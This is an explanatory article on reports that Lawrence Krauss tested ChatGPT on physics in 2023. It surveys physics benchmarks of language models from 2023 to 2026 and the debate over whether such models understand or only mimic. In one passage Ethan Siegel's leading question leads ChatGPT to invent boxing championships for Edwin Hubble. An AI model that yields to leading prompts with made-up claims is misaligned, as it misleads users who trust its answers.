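# Lawrence Krauss's 2023 tests of ChatGPT on physics questions

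## What did Lawrence Krauss ask ChatGPT in 2023, and what did it get wrong?

The theoretical physicist Lawrence Krauss is said to have put physics questions to ChatGPT in 2023 and argued from its confident mistakes that such programs mimic understanding without having it. None of the accessible accounts confirms that he ran these tests, or gives his questions or ChatGPT's answers.

Krauss studies the overlap between particle physics and cosmology. In 1995 he and the cosmologist Michael Turner argued that about 70% of the energy of the universe must be in empty space. Krauss recalls in *The Origins Podcast with Lawrence Krauss* that two groups of observers confirmed the prediction three years later. His books include *The Physics of Star Trek* and *A Universe from Nothing*. His 2023 book *The Edge of Knowledge*, published in Britain as *The Known Unknowns*, is about unsolved problems in science.

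The company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It ran at first on GPT-3.5, a large language model, meaning a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. In March 2023 OpenAI offered paying users a stronger model, GPT-4. The training text for ChatGPT ran to hundreds of gigabytes and stopped at September 2021, according to Nautilus' *What Does ChatGPT Know About Science?*

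To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The program picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different replies. OpenAI also trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, which pushed it towards clear, helpful-sounding prose. No step in this process checks whether each sentence is true before the user sees it.

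A made-up example shows how a fluent mistake can arise. Someone might ask how much longer a ball takes to fall from four times the height, ignoring air resistance. The distance fallen is ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (roughly 10 metres per second squared) and *t* is the time. The ball falls about 5 metres in one second and about 20 in two, so falling from four times the height takes only twice as long. But "four times as long" is also grammatical, repeats the wording of the question and fits the common pattern of one quantity increasing in proportion to another. A model that gives this answer a high probability will state it as confidently as the right one. Training can also teach a model the correct relation, and then the same word-by-word process produces "twice as long".

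It is unknown whether Krauss caught ChatGPT in a mistake of this kind. His podcast notes from late April 2023 to early February 2024 mention no physics test. The most likely occasion was the December 2023 episode with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent the previous year working on AI safety at OpenAI. In the notes to that episode, Krauss calls himself "less worried than some people" about AI but describes no trial of a chatbot. The interviews about his book don't settle the question either. Metacast's *The Known Unknowns* (2023), a listing for his May conversation with the physicist Brian Keating, mentions the risks of AI. In Thought Economics' *Lawrence Krauss*, an undated interview about the same book, he compares AI with earlier upheavals such as fire and the automobile. In a later interview, Blaze News' *'Neither artificial nor intelligent'* (2025), he says chatbots "beautifully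 regurgitate" online information but again mentions no test.

An account may still exist in Krauss's 2023 newsletter posts, any essays he wrote that year for the magazine *Quillette*, or his podcast notes from before late April, none of which have been checked. These sources cover the release of GPT-4 and the months just before it, when a physicist trying out the new chatbot might well have written about it.

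Without the exchanges, we can't say which topics ChatGPT got wrong, what it got right, or whether it corrected itself when challenged. We also can't check Krauss's own corrections, which would matter if a question was ambiguous or left out an assumption. A usable record would include the exact prompts, the full replies, the model version, and whether he asked each question more than once. The version matters because a mistake by GPT-3.5 may reveal little about GPT-4, which scored 28 out of 30 on a test of basic mechanics that Dacey described in *Will AI chatbots replace physicists?* (2023). Other physicists published their own trials, including Perkowitz (2023) in *What does ChatGPT really know about physics?*, but those are not evidence of what Krauss asked.

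## How do his results compare with larger tests, then and since?

Krauss's questions are missing, so a comparison has to rely on the kind of test he is said to have run, an informal one in which one person puts a handful of questions to a chatbot and judges the replies. A single clear failure in such a test shows that the chatbot can get that kind of question wrong, but not how often it does. A physicist looking for weak spots will also ask about things that trip people up, which most users don't ask about. The chatbot might also answer differently on a second try.

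Even a random draw of questions would leave the failure rate very uncertain. Suppose a tester draws five questions at random from a large bank and the chatbot gets three wrong, an error rate of 60%. A model that errs on only 15% of the bank would still miss three or more out of five about one time in forty, and a model that errs on 95% would miss three or fewer about as rarely. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 15% to about 95%, so the result rules out only a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

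A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, narrows the range of plausible accuracy. Several researchers ran large sets of physics questions through ChatGPT's models in 2023.

### Tests of the 2023 models

In January 2023 Gerd Kortemeyer gave GPT-3.5 the work of an introductory physics course, including homework, exam problems and a standard test of concepts. West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, quotes his conclusion that it "would narrowly pass" while making many of a beginner's mistakes.

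West gave the Force Concept Inventory to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. The test has 30 multiple-choice questions on motion and forces, and is designed to distinguish students who understand the ideas from those who have memorised formulas. Random guessing would get about six right. GPT-3.5 got 15 (50%), a little below the 60% that the test's designers treat as the start of Newtonian thinking. GPT-4 got 28. Compared with West's own students at the end of a course, GPT-3.5 would have ranked at the 39th percentile and GPT-4 above the 96th.

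The comparison with students is loose because West changed most of the questions. Neither model could take pictures at the time, so West described the diagrams in words for the 20 questions that refer to them, and thought this might have changed the difficulty of seven. West made small edits to six other questions and left only four as they were. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation of the scores, because West found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied much of the training text, had not indexed the sites most likely to hold solutions.

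One question shows how GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. A ball swings in a circle on a string, and the string breaks while the ball is moving north. The ball continues north in a straight line. GPT-3.5 correctly stated that the ball would leave along the tangent to the circle, but gave that direction as east and then chose the option in which the ball starts north and curves west. GPT-4 answered and explained the question correctly.

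West also repeated each question, up to ten times. About a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied significantly. GPT-4's hardly varied, and its two wrong answers were as consistent as its right ones, so repeating the questions would not have revealed the errors. One wrong answer, about a box pushed against friction, would have been right if air resistance mattered. When West added a line telling the model to ignore air resistance, GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

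The Force Concept Inventory covers a small part of physics at a low level. In *The Impact of AI in Physics Education*, Yeadon and Hardy (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on a wider range of physics, using 1,337 questions. It scored 83.4% on GCSE questions, for pupils in England aged about 16, 63.8% on A-level questions, for pupils aged about 18, and 37.4% on 609 problems from introductory university textbooks. If those 609 problems were a random sample, the margin of error on that score would be about four percentage points either way. Yeadon and Hardy tried asking a question on its own, asking it after some worked examples, and following up with a request to check the answer. None of these methods did consistently better than the others.

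They also gave the model 5,000 arithmetic problems, and its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. On multiple-choice questions, it often worked out an answer that was not listed and then picked the nearest one. Yeadon and Hardy warned that its output tends to sound plausible when it is wrong. They cite an experiment by Dahlkemper and colleagues in which students rated ChatGPT's answers about as highly as a researcher's when the questions were harder than they were used to, but spotted the errors more readily on easier questions. GPT-4 had the same problem. In an earlier trial by Yeadon and another colleague, it typically scored about 50% on Durham University physics exams, and the markers again remarked on how plausible its answers sounded.

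Two physics writers found the same thing with far fewer questions. In an undated Freethink article, *What happens when an astrophysicist puts ChatGPT to the test?*, Ethan Siegel tried four topics that people often get wrong. One was when the last total solar eclipse will happen. The Moon is drifting away from the Earth, so it will one day look too small to cover the Sun. ChatGPT gave the correct rate of drift, 3.8 cm a year, but said that nobody could predict when total eclipses would end. The date can be estimated with one division. The Moon at its nearest now looks about 6.5% wider than the Sun at its smallest, so it has to move out by about 23,000 km, which takes about 600 million years at 3.8 cm a year. After Siegel supplied that figure, ChatGPT repeated it as an estimate.

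On cosmology, ChatGPT placed inflation, the burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe, after the Big Bang and also described it as the cause of the hot Big Bang. Siegel pointed out that these statements contradict each other unless "Big Bang" has two meanings. ChatGPT apologised, then gave much the same explanation. When asked about the astronomer Edwin Hubble, it first said he had no notable boxing record. After Siegel asked a leading question about a boxing title, it said Hubble had won championships in 1919 and 1920, when he was already working at an observatory in California. Siegel was impressed but suspicious, and could not confirm the titles. A tester who had asked only the leading question might have believed the claims.

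Sidney Perkowitz compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in his article for Nautilus. GPT-3.5 identified *E* = *mc*² but described it as turning a large mass into a small amount of energy. This is backwards, since one gram of matter corresponds to about 90 trillion joules. Its description was correct when he entered the equation again. GPT-3.5 could also write out the quadratic formula and then get the numbers wrong. GPT-4 did better on both, but when Perkowitz questioned its correct statement about mass and energy, its replies were confused and did not clearly defend the statement. He also quotes Matt Hodgson, a theoretical physicist at the University of York, who found GPT-3.5 reliable on general questions about well-known physics but poor at detailed calculations.

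The informal tests and the large ones showed the same kind of error. GPT-3.5 could often produce the right general principle but then misapply it, whether it was working out a direction, a date or a sum, and nothing in its tone indicated the mistake. Only the large tests measured how many marks it lost this way, which was about one in six at GCSE and well over half at university level.

Informal questions did reveal errors that the concept test missed. Writing as the parent of a toddler, West asked GPT-4 why a big toy truck pushed off a table kept landing further away than a small car, and whether it was because the truck was bulkier. Things that roll off the same table take the same time to reach the floor, so the truck must have left the edge faster. GPT-4 attributed the result to the truck's greater momentum and never mentioned that it might have been moving faster. Although GPT-4 had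 just scored 28 out of 30 on the concept test, it made serious mistakes in all three of West's short trials with chatty wording. Other people got better answers by phrasing the questions differently. Three trials are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a good reason not to treat the test score as a measure of how well GPT-4 handled physics in everyday conversation.

### Where things stand in 2026

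Those models are long out of date. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, currently scores 90.4% on *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scores 88.5%. The questions differ from Yeadon and Hardy's, so the rise from 37.4% shows only roughly how much models have improved.

Research problems remained difficult for longer. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, published in February 2025, contained 57 new problems ranging from undergraduate to research level, and the best models at the time failed most of the research-level ones. Published scores on such problems still looked poor in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before GPT-6, scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-style challenges, and 47.3% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam.

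Many of the missing marks were due to faults in the tests and their marking. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks in their own specialities. Of 308 errors whose source they traced, 194 came from the benchmark itself, through a wrong official answer or a question that left out something essential. Another 95 came from the marking, and only 19 were mistakes in the model's physics. In one marking error, a program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was written as the equivalent √6*P*/18. After repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on CritPt and 78.7% on the exam. The old and new scores don't cover the same questions, because the physicists threw out 86 of the exam's 202 and reviewed only part of CritPt, but that selection is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

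The remaining mistakes are familiar ones. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass stays on the original path while they are all in the air. GPT-5.6 Sol applied this rule to the landing points in all four attempts, but the fragments can land at different times, in which case the rule doesn't give the answer without a further assumption. In another problem, it calculated all three numbers correctly but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

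The strongest result so far comes from problems that no model could have looked up. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer. One problem is to find the spacing of the disturbances that form at a given height when a fluid flows over a flat plate, which requires simulating the flow in three dimensions and measuring the result. The answers are numbers or expressions that are hard to guess. Each model worked as an agent, with software that let it write and run programs and search the web, but without human hints.

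GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of the 50 problems, for under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, while two Chinese models with downloadable weights got 27 and 21. Without web search, Astra still got 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that the leading models have memorised much of the research literature.

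*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) first gives a lower score for the same test, reporting that Astra solved "nearly 90%" of the problems. That was the score on first marking, against the answers the specialists had supplied. The researchers then gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently missed and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra instead identified errors in the human solutions. The specialists checked, agreed and corrected their work, which raised the score to 49 out of 50. Nearly 90% of 50 is about 44, so roughly five of the official answers must have changed. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote one of them, now runs one of his old papers through Astra each day. He told Kagan-Kans that it points something out in almost every one.

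The one remaining failure is a problem that requires finding an equation that would produce a given curve. The question involves some wordplay, and no other model solved it either.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact score. The researchers ran each agent through the full set only once. Some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers had leaked. The recheck seems to have covered only the problems where Astra and the specialists disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake they shared. The marking also covered only the final answers. In 2023 West found that five of GPT-3.5's 15 correct answers came with a false statement in the explanation, and *TheoPhysEval* gives no such count for Astra. Even with these caveats, the 2023 picture, in which the model was more likely than not to get a university textbook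 problem wrong, is out of date.

Specialists got several answers wrong on problems they had prepared for a benchmark, as the rechecking showed, so a physicist working alone can also make mistakes when marking a chatbot's replies in an informal test.

Physicists still find AI models weak mainly at parts of research other than calculation. Chandra and colleagues write that when a problem proves too hard, agents are not good at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting, as a researcher would. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues base this on their own experience and have not measured it. In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), John Sous, one of the physicists behind the benchmark audit, writes that models working on a long project drift, forget what they had already established and struggle to find the next useful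 step. His team also gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and by September the agents had not fully solved any of them.

Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a debate that Physics World covered some months earlier, argued that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that a model gives only "the consensus response to hard questions". That is a stronger claim than the others make, and a test with set questions can't settle it. Suvrat Raju, who helped to start *TheoPhysEval*, told Kagan-Kans that he plans no second version. The contributors had already sent the hardest problems they could, and what is left is open research, which has no known answers to grade against.

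## Do such mistakes show that a language model only mimics understanding?

No 2023 text has surfaced in which Krauss makes the mimicry claim in his own words. The closest wording comes from the 2025 interview with Blaze News, where he said that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent at this point" and that chatbots regurgitate what is online. The words "at this point" limit the claim to current systems. The reporter adds that chatbots fall short of a sentient intelligence, but sentience means feeling something, and a program might understand physics without feeling anything. Understanding physics means knowing what follows from a law, when the law applies and what would change if the conditions were different.

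People often conflate two arguments for the claim that ChatGPT only mimics understanding, one based on its mistakes and the other on how it works.

### The argument from errors

The argument that the model does not understand the physics has two premises. The first is that someone who understood the physics would not make this mistake, or would at least notice it. The second is that the model makes the mistake and does not notice. The conclusion follows from these premises, and many testers have found such mistakes, so the weak point is the first premise.

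Taken literally, that premise is false, because people who understand a subject still make mistakes in it. Several of the specialists who wrote *TheoPhysEval* got their own answers wrong, and nobody doubts that they understand their fields. Students with a partial understanding often make mistakes, and Kortemeyer saw many of the same ones in GPT-3.5. Freethink's *ChatGPT answers physics questions like a confused C student* compares the chatbot to a student who offers several muddled explanations in the hope that one will earn partial credit. Even a C student understands some of the subject, and GPT-3.5 had the rule about tangents right when it answered that the ball would go east.

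Some mistakes, such as errors in multiplication, tell us very little about whether a model understands. In a comment under Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post from December 2023, the physicist Mark Srednicki doubted that human-level AI was close and noted that ChatGPT had not even learned to multiply. But a pocket calculator multiplies perfectly without understanding anything, and a good mathematician can get a long multiplication wrong when doing it mentally.

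The premise becomes more plausible if it covers only mistakes that a basic check would expose. In the notes to a physics lecture he released in January 2026, Krauss writes that "you can catch nonsense instantly" with tools such as rough estimates in powers of ten and dimensional analysis. Dimensional analysis means keeping track of how each quantity is built from length, time and mass.

The made-up example of the falling ball at the start illustrates his point. The time the ball takes can depend on the height *h*, which is a length, and on *g*, which is a length divided by a time squared. The ball's mass can't matter, because neither *h* nor *g* contains a mass that would cancel it. The only way to combine *h* and *g* into a time is √(*h*/*g*), perhaps multiplied by some plain number. Whatever that number is, a ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to fall. A physicist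 who had written "four times as long" could spot the error without solving the problem.

People with this habit still make such mistakes, but they seldom leave them uncorrected. An uncorrected mistake of this kind is therefore evidence against understanding. To illustrate how strong that evidence might be, suppose that someone who understands a topic gets 5% of such questions wrong and a mere mimic gets 60% wrong. One wrong answer is then twelve times as likely to come from the mimic, so a tester who began with even odds should move to twelve to one in favour of mimicry. But each right answer is about 2.4 times as likely to come from the one who understands, who is right 95% of the time, as from the mimic, who is right 40% of the time. Three right answers to unrelated questions together favour understanding by more than 13 to one, which is enough to outweigh the one wrong answer.

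If every answer is either right or wrong, a sceptic can't consistently treat a model's errors as evidence against understanding while giving its successes no weight. Successes would be no evidence of understanding only if a mimic got as many answers right as someone who understands. The mimic would then also get as many wrong, so errors would be no evidence against understanding either.

To judge understanding, a sceptic can look at the working as well as the answer. A physicist writing in City College of New York's *The Relativity of Thought* asked ChatGPT for physics problems with solutions. One solution reached the correct answer, but its derivation looked like the work of a clueless student who had copied the last line from someone else. An examiner would give few marks for that, and a tester should treat it as weak evidence of understanding. A wrong answer that follows good reasoning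 is likewise only weak evidence against understanding.

GPT-6 Astra's success on research calculations can't show that GPT-3.5 understood mechanics three years earlier. GPT-3.5's grasp was patchy, and its mistakes are fair evidence of that. But Astra's results undercut the more general conclusion that such mistakes reveal a limit on what language models can ever do.

### The argument from mechanism

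The other argument, which does not depend on mistakes, is that a language model only predicts the next piece of text, so even its right answers are imitation. If that is correct, physics questions could never have tested whether ChatGPT understands, because even a perfect score would have left the conclusion unchanged. Anyone who dismisses the 2026 scores for this reason is no longer relying on the 2023 errors either.

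A language model trains by predicting the next word, but that doesn't specify what it has to learn to predict well. Suppose a training text contains thousands of sentences about objects dropped in a vacuum on different planets, each giving the height and the time to fall. With 1,000 heights and eight planets, a model could store 8,000 times, or it could store the formula *t* = √(2*h*/*g*) and eight values of *g*. Only the formula would work for heights missing from the text. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors, and when the examples are varied enough, a rule reduces them with far less storage. A model that had learned the formula would still be predicting the next word when it printed the time.

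Training may not find the rule, because a rough pattern can predict well enough in most cases. The training text also contains many people's misconceptions, which a good predictor of text will learn too. A model that has learned some rules and many rough patterns would likely make mistakes like those of GPT-3.5.

In an experiment with the board game Othello, a language model learned more than surface patterns. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to continue a game with legal moves almost every time. The researchers could work out from the model's internal activity which squares held which colour. When they altered that activity to represent a disc changing colour, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new position. The model had evidently built a representation of the board from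 the move lists and was using it to choose moves. Othello is much simpler than physics, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT has a similar representation of forces and motion. But it does refute the claim that a model trained on prediction can't learn to represent what its training data describes.

A commenter under Physics Forums' *Why ChatGPT AI Is Not Reliable* suggests that the brain, too, might run on relatively simple steps, perhaps even something like predicting the next word. This is speculation, but anyone who argues that a language model only mimics understanding because its steps are simple must also explain why simple steps could produce understanding in a brain but not in a model.

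Krauss would find it hard to deny that a language model understands just because it works in simple steps. In October 2023, in the notes to his podcast episode with the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, he wrote that he had never doubted that free will is an illusion, since biology rests on deterministic physics. He praised Sapolsky for demolishing the idea that "some magic occurs" between neurons and the whole brain. The notes don't mention language models. Still, if neurons can produce a physicist's understanding without magic, a sceptic has to explain what is wrong with the particular steps a language model takes.

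GPT-4 may have missed the obvious point about the toy truck, which a parent could see by watching the table, because it learned only from text and has never pushed or dropped anything. This lack of physical experience is a less convincing reason to think that a language model cannot understand physics in general. Nobody has handled a quark or watched the early universe, and physicists learn about both largely through words, equations and other people's data.

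### Could the right answers be memorised?

A sceptic can accept that a model might learn some physics but doubt that a particular right answer shows this, because the answer may have been in the training text. This is the best reply available, and the early evidence gave it some support. The City College physicist found that ChatGPT produced a well-posed problem with a correct solution only when the problem restated a basic fact of the theory. A program that had mostly memorised its physics would behave the same way.

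Kortemeyer said in Optics & Photonics News' *Teaching physics in the age of GPT* that he should not have been so surprised that ChatGPT passed his course, because solving introductory problems is "a very algorithmic kind of thing". He also worried that schools that drill students for standardised tests are training them to do as well as a machine. If a procedure learned by rote is enough to pass an exam, passing is weak evidence of understanding in students as well as in language models.

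Unpublished problems are a better test. A model that could only retrieve answers should fail nearly all of them, but Astra solved 49 of the 50 in *TheoPhysEval*, or 46 without web search. Unless there was a large-scale leak, it did not copy those answers.

A sceptic could reply that the models have memorised the methods. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the leading models have absorbed much of the research literature, including its formulas. But a model must still recall the relevant formulas, recognise which of them apply, combine them in a way nobody has published and carry a long calculation through to the right result. That is most of what a physicist would mean by understanding a calculation, so anyone who calls it mimicry has to explain what more a specialist does.

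A common answer is that the specialist has new ideas. Aaronson reports that many of his academic colleagues hold this view, and expect language models to keep throwing old ideas "into a statistical blender" without matching human creativity at its best. He wrote that he did not know whether they were right. Even if they are, originality is a higher standard than understanding, since most people who teach physics well have never found a new law.

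### Replies to Krauss and the debate of 2023

There is no known published reply to Krauss by name. Aaronson had the best opportunity to respond. He writes on his blog that he and Krauss recorded a three-hour podcast and discussed AI safety, among other subjects, in the last hour, but he does not mention physics tests there. The arguments below come from the wider debate in 2023 and were not made in response to Krauss.

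Physicists were already saying that chatbots "regurgitate" text. In June 2023 Dacey began his Physics World article with an imaginary physicist who says this and adds that chatbots will take ages to grapple with physical concepts. Dacey called this view "almost certainly misguided" and cited GPT-4's score of 28 out of 30. The score is a reasonable answer to the argument that chatbots' errors show a lack of understanding, but no score can answer the argument based on how they work.

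The best-known argument that language models don't understand appeared in the *New York Times* in March 2023, in an essay by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They argued that the way such programs learn gives them permanent defects. The deepest, in a passage quoted on Jabberwocking, the journalist Kevin Drum's blog, is that the programs can describe and predict but can't say "what is not the case and what could and could not be the case". They considered this ability necessary for explanation, which they called the mark of true intelligence.

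Drum replied that the human brain has significant limitations and permanent defects too. He is right that a defect alone proves little, since by that standard nobody would count as intelligent. But he does not address the specific ability that the essay says is missing.

Physics questions test that ability to some extent, because many of them ask what would happen under conditions that don't hold. On West's box-and-friction question, GPT-4 correctly changed its answer once he ruled out air resistance, so its answer depended on which conditions held. But on the toy truck question, it overlooked the one possibility that mattered. These results suggest that GPT-4 had the ability but used it unreliably, whereas the essay describes the ability as missing altogether.

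David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2023. They cited a 2022 poll in which 480 language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, with the narrow majority saying it could. Krakauer himself answered both yes and no to whether the models understand. Their review raises the possibility that language models have a different kind of understanding, based on a vast store of statistical patterns, while people rely more on a small number of concepts about cause and effect. This would fit a model that outscores almost all of a physics class on a standard test and then makes mistakes on a question about a toy truck. It also suggests that asking which abilities a model has, and how reliably it uses them, is more useful than a single yes-or-no verdict.

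Aaronson argued against people who dismissed the models outright. In early 2023, in *Should GPT exist?*, he wondered how anyone could stop marvelling at the technology long enough "to form and express so many confident opinions". In December he recalled how people had ridiculed him for failing to see that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was just a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning. They saw it as no different from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions.

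His complaint was partly about the burden of proof. Years before, he had said that human-level AI might take thousands of years, and had thought he was admitting ignorance. He later decided that he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted a dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay as they were. This means that the claim that a language model "only predicts words" needs an argument as much as the opposite claim does, though it doesn't show that language models understand anything.

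Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, described a similar lesson in the comments. He wrote that around 2010, researchers believed they understood learning theory fairly well, and it seemed to rule out advances on this scale for a long time, whatever technique anyone tried. He concluded that they had vastly overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Experts had therefore already been badly wrong once about the limits of a simple training method.

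### Krauss's view from 2015 to 2026

Eight years before he tested ChatGPT, Krauss was open to the possibility of machine minds. In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, he wrote that he could imagine no obstacle in principle to a truly self-aware machine, practical difficulties aside. He looked forward to learning which physics questions machines would choose to ask, and wondered when one would first win a Nobel Prize. He also expected quantum computers, if they ever became practical, to have a better "intuitive" understanding of quantum phenomena than people do.

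Krauss's doubts were about energy. He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of what all of humanity was using. The brain uses about 10 watts, a trillion (10¹²) times less. The amount of computing per watt had been doubling about every three years. Since 2⁴⁰ is roughly 10¹², closing the gap would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years. He thought so many doublings were extremely unlikely without a change in the basic way computers work.

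The estimate is for a machine that matches the whole brain, and expert physics has turned out to need much less. Astra's research calculations cost under $3 each. If all of that had paid for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each calculation would have used less than 30 kilowatt-hours. By Krauss's figure, an expert's brain uses 0.08 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day. The ratio is therefore at most about 400, far below a million million. This comparison excludes both the energy used to train the model and the energy used in the expert's education.

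Krauss's 2023 remarks are mostly about the dangers of AI. According to the notes to a May episode of the podcast *Media Masters*, he traces the fear of AI to a larger fear of the unknown. In December, in the notes to the Origins Project Foundation's episode *Scott Aaronson*, he recommended thinking carefully about AI safety in advance.

By 2025, Krauss worried mainly about jobs and wealth. He told Blaze News that AI would displace many workers and that the gains would go to very rich people and companies. He also said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was still a long way off. These views are consistent with the 2015 essay, because a person can believe that machines will one day think without believing that today's chatbots do.

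Keating's *Krauss* (2025), a podcast conversation from November of that year, includes about four minutes on AI and physics. The episode notes list the question of whether AI can ever truly discover new laws, but not Krauss's answer. In February 2026 Krauss and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder discussed claims that machines had proved famous open problems in mathematics. Krauss's notes divide the subject into hype, rediscovery and "what might genuinely be changing" in how mathematicians search for results. A machine that only regurgitates would be more likely to rediscover known results than to change mathematical research.

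Krauss's views changed most clearly in September 2026, on the question of risk. In August he had written in his newsletter, *Critical Mass*, that AI and nuclear weapons might not be the most immediate threat to civilisation. Five weeks later he asked whether AI now "needs to be actively policed or stopped". He said he had for years been sceptical of fears that AI would destroy civilisation, but two recent results from Anthropic had made him reconsider. A system can be dangerous without understanding anything, so this change is not a retraction of "neither artificial nor intelligent", a phrase he has not publicly withdrawn.
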